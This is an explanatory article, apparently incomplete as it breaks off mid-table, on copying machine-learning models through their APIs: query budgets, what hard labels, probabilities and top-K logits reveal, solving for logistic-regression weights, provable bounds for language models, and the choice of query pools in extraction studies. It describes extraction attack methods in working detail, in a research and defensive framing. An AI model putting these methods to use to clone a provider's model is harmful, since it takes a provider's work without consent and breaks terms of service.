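# Copying a Model Through Its API: Query Budgets, Coverage of the Input Space and Measures of Success

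## How a model is copied through its API

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Companies that have trained a valuable model often keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs over the network and receive the model's outputs. A customer who records enough of these inputs and outputs can use them as examples to train another model. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the aim as duplicating what a model does without prior knowledge of its parameters or training data.

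The model behind the API is the target model, and the model that learns from its answers is the substitute model. Papers also call the target the victim, teacher or oracle, and the substitute the surrogate, student or clone. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collects 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on attacks against image classifiers. Language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, became targets later and are the subject of the current commercial disputes.

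### The procedure

The copier first obtains inputs, such as photographs, questions from a public data set, or inputs generated by a program. These do not need labels, because the target will supply them. A query pool is a collection of unlabelled inputs from which the copier picks. The copier then sends inputs to the target and records the answers. Each input sent is a query, and the query budget is the largest number of queries the copier may use. Finally, the copier trains the substitute to reproduce the recorded answers and tests it on inputs not used in training.

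Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, give a compact notation for this. With a budget of B queries, where qᵢ is the i-th query and rᵢ the response recorded for it, the data set and the substitute are

D = {(qᵢ, rᵢ)}, i = 1, …, B

substitute = Train(D)

"Train" stands for the whole training procedure, which includes the kind of model, its starting weights, and the rule for adjusting them. Training usually searches for the model whose outputs differ least, in total, from the recorded responses. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for text. The target affects the calculation only through the rᵢ. If the target behaves oddly on some kind of input and no query comes near that kind, D contains no evidence of the behavior, and the substitute can match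 it only by luck or because it already behaved that way before training.

In a typical small experiment, Liu and colleagues built a query pool from twelve public data sets of user instructions, mathematics problems and factual or common-sense questions, keeping only the inputs. They had a budget of 1,000 queries to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters that stood in for a private one. They trained a related 8-billion-parameter model on the answers and tested it on separate prompts. Other methods train a first substitute on a few answers, use it to choose the next queries, and repeat.

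### Labels, logits and starting points

An API can return more or less detail. A hard label names only the predicted class: "cat". A soft label gives a probability or score for every class, say 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for dog. Inside the classifier those probabilities come from raw scores, the logits, which a function known as softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

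where zᵢ is the logit for class i. Some detail disappears in the conversion. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, give the example of logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10), which yield identical probabilities although the model has scored the two inputs quite differently. For a language model a soft label would be a probability for each possible next token. An API that returns only text withholds these, so the copier sees the tokens the model produced and none of the alternatives it weighed.

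Many models also turn an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position. Inputs that the model treats as similar have positions near each other. A copier can use embeddings to check whether a set of queries is spread out or bunched together.

Copiers rarely train the substitute from scratch. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, which in an extraction is D. For language models, the copier often fine-tunes a smaller pretrained model as the substitute. Starting from a pretrained model makes it harder to tell how much the queries contributed. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a copier has an advantage when the pretraining data resembles the data of the target's task, and that earlier work on image classifiers had overlooked this. A substitute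 that scores well may have been able to do much of the task before the first query, so a fair test must compare its score with that of the same starting model without the target's answers.

### Three goals

Nobody can recover the exact weights of an ordinary neural network from its answers alone. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias (a constant added to the input) of one such unit by any positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves every output of the network unchanged. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same behaviour, and queries cannot show which one the provider is running.

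Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals that remain. Write f for the target and f̂ for the substitute.

Functional equivalence requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that no user would ever send. This is the hardest goal that access to inputs and outputs permits, and in the worst case it is infeasible. A small network can return zero everywhere except in one tiny region of its input space, and a copier who has not queried that region cannot know it exists. The paper constructs two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and a width of 30, that is about 10²⁴ queries. These networks were designed to be hard to extract. The same researchers recovered the weights of ordinary two-layer networks, up to changes that don't affect behaviour,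 by a direct calculation that needs very precise logits. Training a substitute on the model's answers is a different method with a less demanding goal.

Fidelity measures how often the substitute agrees with the target on inputs from a chosen distribution, including when the target is wrong. Task accuracy measures how often the substitute is correct, regardless of the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues consider task accuracy the easiest of the three goals because the substitute need not reproduce the target's mistakes.

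For a classifier and N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, Oliynyk and colleagues give the two measures as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] counts 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The only change is what the substitute's answer has to match: the correct label or the target's answer. Suppose ten photographs each show a cat or a dog, and the target gets photographs 9 and 10 wrong. Three possible substitutes compare with it as follows.

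| Substitute | Wrong on | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| B | none | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 8/10 | 6/10 |

Substitute B is the better classifier but the worse copy. Substitute C has exactly the target's accuracy but disagrees with it on four photographs out of ten, so equal accuracy is weak evidence of copying. If the target's accuracy is a and the substitute's is b, fidelity must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. This range tends to be narrower for more accurate targets. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on photographs of house numbers, the target was right 97.36% of the time, and a substitute reached 95.82% accuracy and 96.38% fidelity. The target made so few errors that the substitute's accuracy and fidelity could not differ much.

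Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement on a test set resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model can accept. A substitute can match the target well on ordinary photographs and badly on random pixels, and whether that matters depends on the substitute's purpose. Someone who wants a free replacement for a paid service cares about accuracy on ordinary inputs, while someone who wants to study the target's weaknesses in private, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, also needs the substitute to reproduce the target's mistakes.

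### From compression to extraction

The training step predates the dispute over it. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published model compression, a method for replacing an ensemble (many models whose outputs are combined) with a single small network. Ba and Caruana describe the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model, collecting its scores, and training the small model on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

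Ba and Caruana showed that a network can learn better from a model's answers than from the labels that model was trained on. On a speech-recognition task, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels. A similar network trained to mimic an ensemble of nine larger networks had an error rate of 21.6%. Their largest mimic reached 20.0%, still worse than the ensemble's 18.5%. They attributed the gap to a shortage of unlabelled data, because they had no new recordings and had reused the training set.

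The name distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued for soft labels because the relative probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. A classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Probabilities this small barely affect training, so Hinton and his colleagues spread them more evenly by dividing the logits by a constant above one, the temperature, before applying softmax. In one test on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the inputs used to train the small network. It still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, but only after they corrected its bias against the unseen digit, tuning the correction on that same test set. The network had evidently learned much about what a 3 looks like from the soft labels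 of other digits.

In all this work, the person training the small model also controlled the large one. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied models through an API. They trained simple models (logistic regressions and decision trees) in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to act as targets, then extracted copies that agreed with the targets on all tested inputs. In some cases they solved equations for the parameters instead of training a substitute. The motives they listed for copying a model were avoiding per-query charges, learning about private training data, and getting past a model that filters spam or malware.

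Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had only the last motive in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They wanted adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a classifier err, but the standard ways of making them require the model's weights. So they trained a substitute on hard labels from a remote target, choosing inputs to approximate the target's decision boundaries (the borders where its answer changes from one class to another) rather than to maximise accuracy. They then used the substitute to make adversarial examples, and a target hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. A substitute can therefore be useful without being a particularly accurate classifier.

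### Permission and theft

Distillation with the owner's consent is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The same post accuses three competitors of illicit distillation, on the grounds that they broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, used fraudulent accounts, and acquired capabilities for a fraction of what independent development would cost. Google calls such copying intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Bill Huizenga, a US representative who has proposed sanctions for it, describes it in much the same words in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI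 model copying by Chinese firms*.

These descriptions come from the companies whose models were copied and from a legislator on their side, and the law is less settled than their wording suggests. In *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the law student Tiwari (2026) concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal" in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, which a model's output lacks. Trade-secret law fits badly because the API gives its answers to any customer, although one appeals court has held that harvesting public data by bot, at a scale no person could manage, can be improper. Breach of contract is the most direct claim, since the major providers' terms forbid using outputs to train competing systems, but a contract binds only the customer who accepted it and not a third party who buys the answers later. Tom's Hardware's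 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also raises a moral objection, that the companies complaining could themselves be accused of having trained on pirated books and scraped articles. The term "distillation attack" has no official definition either. A bill introduced in Congress in October 2026, which MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes, would have the US standards agency work with industry to define it.

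Tiwari wants Congress to write a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction, but the number of queries is a poor measure of how much of a model someone has copied. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible inputs. Any query budget covers almost none of them, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries, their substitutes failed to learn. Someone with a budget of B queries must therefore choose which inputs to send, and then how to compare the substitute with the target to tell whether the copying worked.

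## What a query budget measures and what each answer reveals

A budget of 50,000 queries gives little idea of how hard an extraction was. The copier may not have needed all of them, the target may have been large or small, and each answer may have contained one word or thousands of numbers. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers on image classifiers they reviewed into four groups by the largest number of queries each paper used: fewer than 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 1 million, and more than 1 million. Some papers gave no number. Most individual experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. Experiments with over a million were mostly data-free extractions, in which the substitute trains only on generated inputs. A copier who uses real images usually runs out of them before reaching a million queries.

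Oliynyk and colleagues object to drawing strong conclusions from these groups, because each paper's figure is an upper bound its authors chose, and the substitute may have stopped improving long before the last query. They use "query budget" only for a limit imposed from outside, such as the copier's money or the service's cap on requests, and "number of queries" for what the method needs to reach its result. Published figures mix the two. One researcher stops at 50,000 queries because the data set has 50,000 images, another because the substitute has stopped improving, and both report 50,000. Some figures also leave out the queries used to label a validation set, which the copier uses to decide when to stop training, although the target has to answer those too.

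### Six ways of counting

When two extractions of text classifiers produce substitutes that agree with their targets equally often, the unit of measurement can determine which extraction appears to need the smaller query budget.

In extraction A, the target model sorts letters of about 500 tokens each. It has 10 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 examples. The copier sends it 20,000 letters at $1 per million tokens, and the substitute stops improving after 18,000. In extraction B, the target model sorts messages of about 50 tokens each. It has 100 million parameters and was trained on 200,000 examples. The copier sends it 60,000 messages at $5 per million tokens, and the substitute stops improving after 12,000.

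| Unit | Extraction A | Extraction B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | 20,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Queries before performance levels off | 18,000 | 12,000 | B |
| Queries sent per target parameter | 0.002 | 0.0006 | B |
| Queries sent per target training example | 0.2 | 0.3 | A |
| Tokens sent | 10 million | 3 million | B |
| Money | $10 | $15 | A |

Which row matters most depends on the question. If a service caps requests per customer, it is the raw count. For comparing two methods of choosing queries, it is the point where performance levels off, since queries after that are wasted. The two ratios are meant to account for the difficulty of the target. In the papers Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, most experiments with up to 50,000 queries used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free extractions with millions of queries used at least 100. Those targets were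 trained on small, low-resolution images, and nobody knows whether the same ratios would hold for harder tasks.

Money is the easiest unit to interpret, but it goes out of date the fastest. In 2016 Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, and the most expensive extraction that Tramèr and colleagues ran there cost 15 cents. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model services now bill by the token, so a thousand requests for long worked solutions cost far more than a thousand requests for one-word answers. The bill also leaves out the computing time needed to train the substitute, and the copier may have to try several designs before one works.

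Whatever the unit, research budgets are large compared with some real limits. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI models, most of which outsiders could not query at all. Some of the others allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries, but unlimited access was the second most common answer.

### What a label can carry

A query is worth only as much as its answer. A hard label picks out one of k classes, so it carries at most log₂(k) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. With ten classes that is about 3.32 bits, and for 1,000 labels the limit is

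1,000 × log₂(10) ≈ 3,322 bits

The answers to 1,000 queries, each naming one of ten classes, can come out in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so they carry at most about 3,322 bits of information about the target model. Even a tiny network of 2,225 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes 71,200 bits to write down. The labels therefore cannot determine its parameters, though they may be enough to train a good substitute, especially a pretrained one.

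Labels rarely carry the maximum, because a copier can often guess them. Suppose the substitute already predicts the target's answer 90% of the time, and the target's remaining answers fall evenly on the other nine classes. The average information in a new label is then

−0.9 log₂(0.9) − 0.1 log₂(0.1/9) ≈ 0.79 bits

That is less than a quarter of the limit. Random queries become less informative as the substitute improves, which is one reason to select queries deliberately.

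Soft labels reveal more than hard labels. The probabilities for k classes add up to one, so they contain k − 1 free numbers, and the information in each depends on how many digits the service returns. A two-class probability rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a hard label. An exact probability has no such limit, which lets someone copying a simple model skip training altogether.

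### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p for one of two classes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β)))

Tramèr and colleagues exploited the fact that this can be turned round:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The copier chose the x values and the service returned p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. Each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries settle all of them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. With two inputs, three queries are enough:

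| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8808 | 2 | w₁ = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₂ = −1 |

Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on a range of two-class data sets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. A logistic regression with 112 inputs takes 113 queries whether it was trained on a thousand examples or a billion, so the ratio of queries to training examples is meaningless for this method.

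The calculation depends on exact probabilities. If the service rounds to two decimal places, the 0.8808 in the table becomes 0.88, and the copier knows only that the right-hand side of the equation lies between about 1.95 and 2.04. Rounding loses more information when the probability is close to 1, because every right-hand side above about 5.3 comes back as 1.00. With rounded answers, three queries leave a range of possible weights, and the copier needs more queries to narrow it.

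Hard labels reveal even less. The three answers in the table become "no", "yes" and "no", which show only whether w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β is above or below zero. Doubling both weights and β leaves every label unchanged, so no number of labels can recover the scale of the parameters or the probabilities that depend on it. A copier can still locate the boundary between the classes by searching for inputs where the label flips. For the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this search took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving the equations took.

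Neural networks also break the method because their equations are not linear in the unknowns, so the copier has to search for a solution numerically and may settle on a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs with half a query per parameter, and on 99.96% with five. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that a copier must also know how the target is built to write down the equations. Providers of large models often keep that secret.

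Recovering every parameter of a language model with 70 billion parameters would take 350 billion queries at five queries per parameter, but imitating its behaviour may take far fewer, because the copier can leave most of the parameters undetermined. In another test by Tramèr and colleagues, on a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns, a tenth as many equations as unknowns were enough to bring the copy's probabilities to within roughly a thousandth of the target's.

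### Text, top-K scores and full logits

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Services differ in how much of this they return. At one extreme, the copier sees only the text. A token from the 151,936-token vocabulary of the open-weight model Qwen3-0.6B carries at most 17.2 bits, and usually far less, since most words in a sentence are easy to guess. If the service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, one answer also reveals very little about those probabilities. Measuring a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 repetitions of the same query. At the other extreme, the service returns all 151,936 logits at every position.

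Some services return scores for only the K most likely tokens, often 5 or 20. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this leaves undetermined by working out how far apart two next-token probability distributions can be if both would produce the same top-K answer. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each token. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

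The result depends on whether the service returns probabilities or only relative scores. With relative scores, the copier can compare the visible tokens with each other but does not know what share of the total they make up. The largest possible distance is then

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ the lowest score shown, and Z the sum of e^score over the K visible tokens. The formula compares two extreme cases. In one, the hidden tokens all have zero probability. In the other, every hidden token scores as high as the last visible one.

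If a vocabulary has ten tokens and an answer shows two, with e^score equal to 6 and 1, each of the eight hidden tokens can add anything from 0 to 1 to the total. The leading token's probability could then be anywhere from 6/15 (0.40) to 6/7 (about 0.86), and U_K, the largest distance, is 8/15 (about 0.53). If the service instead returns actual probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, the hidden tokens must share exactly 0.3. The copier still doesn't know how they divide it, but U_K falls to 0.3.

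On a version of Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned for mathematics, Nie and colleagues measured an average U_K of 0.908 with 20 visible scores and 0.809 with 100. These values, which suggest that top-K answers are nearly useless to a copier, apply to services that return relative scores. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that many production services return normalised log-probabilities, from which the copier can calculate the hidden share. For those services, the average at K = 20 was 0.176. Both K = 20 averages are worst cases. One of the extremes used to calculate the 0.908 has more than 150,000 hidden tokens all tied with the twentieth, which no working language model would produce, and a copier who knows which model the target started from can often rule out much of the range.

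Uncertainty about the probabilities was a poor predictor of how much ability the substitute acquired. The target in this experiment scored 4.0% on a set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning and 44.6% after. Nie and colleagues trained substitutes from the model as it was before fine-tuning, using three kinds of answer, and calculated how much of the 40.6-point gain each substitute recovered.

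| Answers used for training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Top-K scores on mathematics prompts | 12% |
| Full logits on mathematics prompts | 56% |
| Solutions written by the target | 96% |

The substitute trained on full logits removed 99% of a baseline model's divergence from the target's next-token probabilities but gained little more than half of the mathematical ability. Another substitute, trained on top-K scores for text unrelated to the task, recovered 28% of that ability, although its probabilities were further from the target's than the baseline's were.

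The logit methods used the target's scores only on the prompt text, while the written solutions let the substitute learn from each step of the target's reasoning. The comparison therefore does not show that text contains more information than logits. A service that returned logits along with each solution would reveal at least as much as the solution alone. For one small model and a substitute with the same starting weights, the experiment does show that hiding scores offers little protection when the target writes out its reasoning. It also shows that counting queries is misleading without considering what each one returns, which can be a single token or a whole solution.

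In 2024 Carlini and colleagues also used scores from production APIs to calculate the weights of a language model's final layer, according to Nie and colleagues. This recovers one component of the target but does not produce a substitute that can imitate it.

### Proven query bounds for language models

An experiment shows what budget worked for a particular target, while a theorem can give a budget that suffices for every target of a sufficiently restricted kind. For language models, the restriction is on the rank of a very large matrix. The matrix has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, and each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank is the number of rows needed to write all the others as weighted sums. If it is low, the model's probabilities after any beginning can be calculated as weighted sums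 of its probabilities after a few reference beginnings.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that a copier can learn any model for which this rank is at most S. Each query is a beginning of the copier's choice, and the answer is a single continuation drawn at random, so the copier sees only text. For a vocabulary of O tokens, texts of length T and a permitted error η, the number of queries is

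polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η

and with probability at least 1 − η the copy is within a total variation distance of η from the target. A polynomial is a great improvement on trying every text, of which there are Oᵀ. The algorithm stores a small set of reference beginnings and represents the text written so far as a weighted sum of them, updating the weights with each new token. Small errors in the weights would multiply as the text grows, so it corrects them at every step by solving an optimisation problem.

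The class of models covered includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves between a fixed number of internal states. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), it does not include modern language models. Among beginnings sampled from a modern model, the continuations that are likely after one are almost never likely after another. The rows of the table therefore have almost nothing in common, and none is a weighted sum of the others.

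Golowich and colleagues therefore fill the table with logits instead of probabilities, which brings out a shared structure. They prove that if the table of logits is close enough to one of rank d, a polynomial number of queries is again enough. Their algorithm keeps a list of test continuations and uses a set of reference beginnings to try to predict the target's logits on new text. When a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the list and starts again. In a table of rank d, this can happen only about d times at each position, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed.

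This theorem assumes a more powerful query than Liu and Moitra allow. The copier may submit any sequence of tokens and receives the full set of next-token logits, whereas a commercial service would return text or a few scores. The algorithm also submits odd sequences, which it builds by joining pieces of two unrelated texts and adding an arbitrary token to each piece.

A bigger problem is that the table may not be close enough to low rank for the proof to apply. The proof requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to shrink as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. When Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, an open language model, for ranks from 5 to 500, it shrank as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high. They describe their assumption as matching the measurements except for the exponent, but the proof depends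 on that exponent being large. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The resulting rank-4,000 model wrote readable but clumsy sentences.

A polynomial bound also does not give a specific query budget. If the number of queries grew with the square of the vocabulary, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens alone would contribute a factor of 23 billion. Neither theorem gives a number of queries sufficient to copy a commercial language model, or shows that a smaller number would fail.

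The choice of inputs also matters in theory. Even a model of logit rank 2 can contain a noisy parity, a pattern that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random samples of the model's output. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues avoids this obstacle because it can choose its queries.

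## Where the queries come from

A copier's knowledge of the target limits what can go into a query pool. In their review of image-classifier extractions, Oliynyk and colleagues sort pools by how closely they resemble the target's training data. For a target that identifies bird species, the categories are as follows.

| Pool | Example | What the copier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Photographs from the collection used for training | Access to that collection or its source |
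| Problem-domain data | Bird photographs from another website | Knowledge of the task |
| Unrelated natural data | Photographs of furniture, food and streets | Any large image collection |
| Artificial data | Generated birds, or random pixels | A program that produces images |

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that, of 44 papers, 49% used unrelated images, 33% original data, 27% artificial images and 18% problem-domain data, with some papers using more than one type. It is odd that so few used problem-domain data, because anyone who knows what a classifier does can usually collect suitable images.

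Original data is popular partly because it is convenient in a laboratory. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses 60% of each data set to train the target, 20% for the extraction and 20% for testing. The copier's inputs therefore come from the same source as the target's training data, and an outsider would rarely have access to that source.

### Why unrelated inputs can work

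A bird classifier given a photograph of a sofa still returns a bird label. The label shows which side of the target's decision boundaries the photograph falls on, even though it is useless as a description of the sofa.

Suppose a target model separates zebras from horses only by how striped an image is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers "zebra" above 0.6. A copier who has only photographs of shirts can send one that measures 0.55 and another that measures 0.65. The target answers "horse" to the first and "zebra" to the second, so the copier learns that the boundary lies between those values without using a picture of an animal. If the target also uses the shape of the ears, the copier can't learn that part of the rule from shirts.

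The trick requires a substitute that can already measure stripes, and this is where pretraining helps. In a typical image network, most of the layers turn an image x into a list of d numbers called features, written φ(x), and the last layer turns those into logits:

z = Wφ(x) + b

If the substitute already computed the same features as the target, only the weights W and the constants b would be unknown. With exact logits, d + 1 queries would be enough to solve for them, by the same reasoning as for logistic regression. ResNet-34, a widely used image network, has 512 features at this stage, so 513 images would be enough, almost regardless of what they showed. In practice, training the target on its task changes the features too, so the substitute has to learn those changes from images in which the relevant features may barely appear.

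Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021), in *Copycat CNN*, looked for evidence of this overlap inside two targets, one for handwritten digits and one for facial expressions. They recorded the 4,096 values that each network computes just before its logits, and plotted them in two dimensions for training images and for unrelated photographs. The photographs were more scattered but covered the regions of the training images fairly well. The method favoured this result because, for each training image, the researchers picked three neighbouring photographs with the same label from a sample of 200,000. They also standardised the two sets of values separately, which centres both on the same point. The plot therefore shows the best matches in a large sample and gives little idea of where a typical unrelated photograph falls.

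Random pixels are harder to use as queries because they contain none of the shapes and textures that a network's features respond to. A target may give nearly all of them the same label, and the copier then learns almost nothing. This may be why Papernot and colleagues had no success with noise.

### Copies made from unrelated photographs and random words

In their first experiments, in 2018, Correia-Silva's group copied models that classified facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings and returned only hard labels. Substitutes trained on unrelated photographs reached at least 93.7% of their targets' performance, and adding some images from the problem domain raised that minimum to 98.6%.

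For the 2021 paper, Correia-Silva and colleagues extended the method to seven tasks and merged public data sets into a pool of 3,088,392 photographs. When a target labels unrelated photographs, it uses some labels much more often than others, so they repeated images from the rare classes and dropped images from the common ones until the classes were equal in size. The pool was far larger than the targets' training sets. For example, it was about 69 times as large as the set of 45,000 images used to train one target, an object classifier.

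In some of these tests, unrelated photographs produced better substitutes than problem-domain images did. Oliynyk and colleagues object to concluding from this that a copier doesn't need relevant data, because the query budgets were far from equal. In their summary of the object-recognition results, a substitute reached 90% accuracy with 269,000 problem-domain queries and 94% with 3.4 million queries listed as unrelated. The 3.4 million figure is about the size of both pools combined, so the second substitute may also have learned from problem-domain images.

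In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used a budget of 60,000 queries and targets that returned a probability for every class. They drew queries at random from two pools: ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They also tested a policy that learned which categories to query. For comparison, they trained substitutes on the target's answers to its own training images. All percentages below are accuracies except those in the third column.

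| Target's task | Target | Classes also found in ImageNet pool | Substitute, random ImageNet queries | Substitute, random OpenImages queries | Substitute, target's training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 82.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 54.3% |

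The eye-disease result is the most surprising because the substitutes got almost half the test images right, even though neither pool shared a category with the target and guessing would score 20%. Orekondy and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity, so the experiment shows that unrelated photographs can produce a usable replacement but doesn't show how closely it imitates the target.

Conditions were favourable because the target and substitute were both ResNet-34 networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which is close to the ideal case of shared features. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the method worked well in later tests, provided both networks were pretrained.

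Those later tests come from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which also points out that the method assumes the target returns a full list of probabilities for every query. The assumption mattered a great deal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, a substitute trained on 100,000 unrelated images reached 88.2% accuracy when the target returned probabilities and 53.6% when it returned only labels. The target itself scored 94.6%. Orekondy and colleagues found a smaller loss on their 256-object target, where a substitute trained on labels alone kept between 0.76 and 0.84 of the accuracy it had with probabilities. Copycat CNN succeeded with labels alone, but its three million queries may have made up for the missing probabilities.

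Unrelated inputs are also useless if the service returns no results for them. Orekondy and colleagues queried a commercial service that describes faces. It returned nothing for images without a face, so they had to use two pools of face photographs. With about $30 of queries, their substitute models reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

*Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), by Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, copied text models that did tasks such as answering questions about a passage. These targets were built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The queries were random sequences of words, adjusted by simple rules to the format of each task, and they were enough to train effective substitutes, which also started from a pretrained language model. Random words probably resemble such a model's training data more than random pixels resemble an image network's, since each word keeps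 its usual associations even when the sentence makes no sense. But the targets gave short answers of a fixed kind, so the result is little evidence of how well random queries would copy a model that writes long ones.

### The same targets with three different pools

To compare pools fairly, a researcher has to hold the budget, target and substitute constant. Oliynyk and colleagues did this with three targets trained on CIFAR-10, all of which returned only labels:

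- SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters, trained from scratch (91.76% accuracy)
- ResNet-34, with about 21 million parameters, trained from scratch (93.61%)
- ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%)

The study ran 180 extractions against each target, one for every combination of three substitute designs, three query pools, five budgets and four ways of picking queries. The substitutes were a SimpleNet trained from scratch, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 that were both pretrained on ImageNet.

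Each pool had 45,000 images for training. The original data came from CIFAR-10, and the problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, a data set with the same ten classes. For the artificial pool, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions, with prompts such as "cat photo". They call this data-free extraction, although the copier has to know the class names and the generator had been trained on real photographs.

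The table gives fidelity on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and a ResNet-18 substitute, with queries picked at random.

| Query budget | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
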